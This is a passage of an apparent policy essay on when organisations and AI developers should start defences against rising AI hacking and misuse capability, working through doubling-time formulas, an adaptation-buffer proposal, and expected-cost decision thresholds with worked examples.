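In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky defended a related approach. A developer commits in advance that *if* a model gains a certain ability, *then* particular protections must be in place, and it tests for early signs so that the ability doesn't take it by surprise. The difficulty is deciding how early the signs have to be. If testers check every $T$ months, a safeguard takes $L$ months to build and capability doubles every $d$ months, the alarm should go off at least

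$$\frac{T + L}{d}$$

doublings below the dangerous level. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) offers a realistic value for $L$. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of building a better internal method for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards by January 2027, and it finished in October, after seven and a half months. With tests every six months and a safeguard that takes as long as that, the alarm should go off 1.7 doublings early if capability doubles every eight months, or about a third of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the alarm should go off 2.9 doublings early, at about a seventh.

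Even a company that acts only on measured capability levels needs a trend to set its safety margin. If capabilities start growing faster and the company keeps the old margin, its warning will come too late.

The remaining reply is to act when nobody can rule out the danger, as OpenAI did for biology. Anthropic did something similar after it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its older research threshold. It committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for each later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold. This approach is manageable when the precaution is a report or a filter. If the precaution were stopping all development, development would stay stopped almost permanently.

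### Using the time before an ability spreads

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggests another source of warning. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she starts from the falling cost of reaching any given level of capability. At first only a few rich laboratories can build a model with a new ability, but later many others can do it much more cheaply. Permanently keeping the ability from everyone else would take increasingly intrusive control over computers and research, so she proposes using the interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare.

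Under this proposal, governments begin preparing when the first frontier model shows a dangerous ability. They use the time before other models catch up to find out how people might misuse the ability and to strengthen whatever it threatens, for example by repairing software or screening DNA orders. The policy depends only on estimating how long that catch-up will take, which is easier than predicting when a frontier model will first gain the ability.

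For hacking, however, the buffer is short, at four to six months by the NCSC's figure. If a defence takes $L$ months and the buffer lasts $B$ months, work has to start $L - B$ months before the first frontier model has the ability. Organisations can change passwords and repair a list of known flaws within the buffer. A hospital service that needs four years would have to start at least three and a half years before a frontier model has the ability, so it has to rely on a forecast.

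A buffer also protects only against people who have to wait for it to end. A state might steal the weights on the first day, and a customer who gets around the safeguards on a publicly sold model can use the ability immediately. If a company uses the first model only internally, outsiders may not know that the buffer has begun. The 30-day review in the US order could help with this last problem if companies take part.

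Toner's proposal still seems to be one of the better uses of a temporary restriction. Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software about two months to repair flaws by giving them access to Mythos Preview before it offered a similar model to the public. A government lengthens this buffer when it slows the spread of a capability.

### A defence that takes 18 months

Suppose a company needs 18 months to replace an old system for controlling access to its network. Its advisers think AI will be able to break the old system once hacking capability has doubled four more times, which means a sixteenfold increase in time horizon. If the threat is $n$ doublings away, each taking $d$ months, and the defence takes $L$ months, the time to spare is

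$$S = nd - L$$

The first time-to-spare column below uses the advisers' figure. The next shows the time to spare if the advisers were one doubling too optimistic, and the last shows it if the company's likely attackers have to wait five months for an open model with the same ability.

| Doubling time | Threat arrives after | Time to spare | If only three doublings away | If attackers wait five months |
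|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 32 months | 14 months | 6 months | 19 months |
| 4.7 months | 18.8 months | 0.8 months | 3.9 months late | 5.8 months |
| 3.6 months | 14.4 months | 3.6 months late | 7.2 months late | 1.4 months |

The first two doubling times are AISI's November 2025 and February 2026 estimates for hacking, and the third is METR's recent estimate for mostly software tasks. A company planning in November 2025 would have thought it could safely wait more than a year before starting its 18-month project. The February estimate put the threat at 18.8 months after November, which left only 15.8 months. Even if the company had started the project that month, it would have finished more than two months late.

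The break-even doubling time is $L/n$, or 4.5 months. The estimates fall on both sides of it, and an error of one doubling in the advisers' guess matters about as much as the choice of trend. The company has to decide how much risk of being late it will accept, rather than base its plans on one row of this table.

### When to act early

Let $C$ be the extra cost of starting the defence now instead of waiting. Let $D$ be the loss the company would suffer if it waited and the ability arrived before the defence was ready, and let $p$ be the probability of that. Waiting costs $pD$ on average. Starting now is cheaper on average if $pD > C$, or

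$$p > \frac{C}{D}$$

If acting early costs £1 million and prevents a £20 million loss, a ratio of 1:20, the company should act once $p$ is above 5%. If it costs £10 million to prevent the same loss, a ratio of 1:2, $p$ has to be above 50%.

Suppose the planners are 80% confident that capability doubles every eight months, and assign the remaining 20% to a doubling time of 4.7 months. If they start now, they finish in month 18, which is in time at either rate. If they start in six months, they finish in month 24, which is too late at the faster rate. So $p$ is 20%. They should pay the £1 million, even though they think the faster rate is unlikely, but not the £10 million.

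This rule does not require capability to last for ever. Suppose there is an even chance that a government will soon withdraw the dangerous model, reducing the loss from £20 million to £5 million. The average loss is then £12.5 million, and the thresholds rise to 8% and 80%. The company's estimate of 20% still falls between them, so its two decisions stay the same. Someone who rejects monotonicity completely can still have good reason to start building a defence today.

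Whether a capability can decline matters more for deciding how long to maintain a defence. If the capability might disappear, a filter that the company rents by the month has an advantage over a building it can't sell.

The simple rule also assumes that the defence works completely. If it prevents only a fraction $e$ of the loss, the condition becomes $p > C/(eD)$. A defence that prevents half the loss is worth £1 million when $p$ is above 10%, but it can never be worth more than £10 million. A defence that arrives late also prevents only part of the loss. At the 3.6-month doubling time, a company that starts now is exposed for 3.6 months, and one that starts a year from now is exposed for 15.6 months, so expecting to miss the deadline is not a reason to stop.

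Some measures are hard to undo, and some alarms turn out to be false. Both add a cost $K$ that the company pays only if the threat doesn't arrive. Acting early is then worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C + K}{D + K}$$

With $K$ at £4 million, the thresholds rise from 5% to 21% and from 50% to 58%. The planners' 20% estimate would now fall just below the threshold even for the £1 million measure, so they would wait. A review date can keep $K$ small. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* (in French) describes a six-week delay that Anthropic has introduced in developing new models. The company plans to reassess the delay in January and extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

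The harm from false alarms is harder to limit. If a company acts whenever the risk reaches 5%, about 19 in 20 alarms near that threshold will be false, even if every estimate is correct. Directors who don't understand this in advance may start ignoring the warnings. When no attack comes, an agency loses less credibility if it asked businesses to make useful repairs than if it asked them to shut systems down.

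Waiting can pay off if it brings better information. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new estimate, due in three months, will show that the defence isn't needed. Waiting for it saves $0.6C$ on average. It also creates a chance $r$ that the company will lose $D$ because it started three months later. Waiting is better only if

$$r < 0.6 \times \frac{C}{D}$$

which is 3% for the cheap measure and 30% for the expensive one. Companies should therefore do the cheap things immediately and study the expensive ones for longer. They should also be realistic about what the next measurement will tell them. Zero Energy, for example, can no longer distinguish the Astra models from anything stronger.

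### Planning without a trend

In scenario planning, planners write down several futures, like those in the official sets described earlier, and look for measures that do tolerably well in all of them. They don't have to choose a doubling time. This suits projects like the hospital software, because trend projections become more uncertain the further ahead they go. At the rates in the table, four doublings take 14 to 32 months, and ten take 36 to 80 months.

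The weakness of a list of scenarios is that it has no probabilities. One common way to choose without them is to minimise the largest regret, which is the most the company could have saved by deciding differently. Its regret is $C$ if it acts and no threat comes, and $D - C$ if it waits and the threat comes. It therefore acts whenever $C/D$ is below one half, the same threshold as the earlier rule gives for someone who thinks the threat has a 50% chance of arriving in time. Using this method therefore means treating even an outlandish scenario as if it had a 50% chance of happening.

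A trend is most useful when a defence takes about a year or two to put in place and the decision is close. Planners can use the trend to estimate a probability, compare it with $C/D$, and revise it as new models appear. If a defence takes a week, they can wait for a measurement. If it takes ten years, the trend's forecast for the end of that period is so uncertain that scenarios are probably a better guide.

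Basic security avoids much of the problem, because it also protects against people who don't use AI. If it prevents ordinary losses worth $G$, its real cost is only $C - G$, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C - G}{D}$$

When $G$ is larger than $C$, the company should act even if it thinks AI will never improve again. ITPro reports that in the NCSC's annual review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with public-facing software, deceptive messages, misuse of real accounts, or remote-access services. Organisations can already reduce all four with the measures that the security agencies recommend.

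Basic security is therefore the right place to start, but some of it is expensive. Haigh wants organisations to repair flaws within hours and to replace internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. For a hospital whose scanners run on old software, that is a large project with a long lead time, so the decision rule applies to it too. Zero Energy had many of the recommended protections, including a separate computer for administrators and automatic defences on each machine, but the Astra models still got in, and the company had no staff to notice them. Paying people to watch a network every night is a continuing cost, and how much monitoring to buy depends partly on how capable the attackers will be.

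Planners should also add a scenario missing from the official sets, in which defenders lose capability, as the users of Mythos 5 did in June 2026. An organisation that relied on that model could have kept a weaker open-weight model ready on its own machines at comparatively little cost, and this backup would have been useful whether frontier capability was rising or falling.
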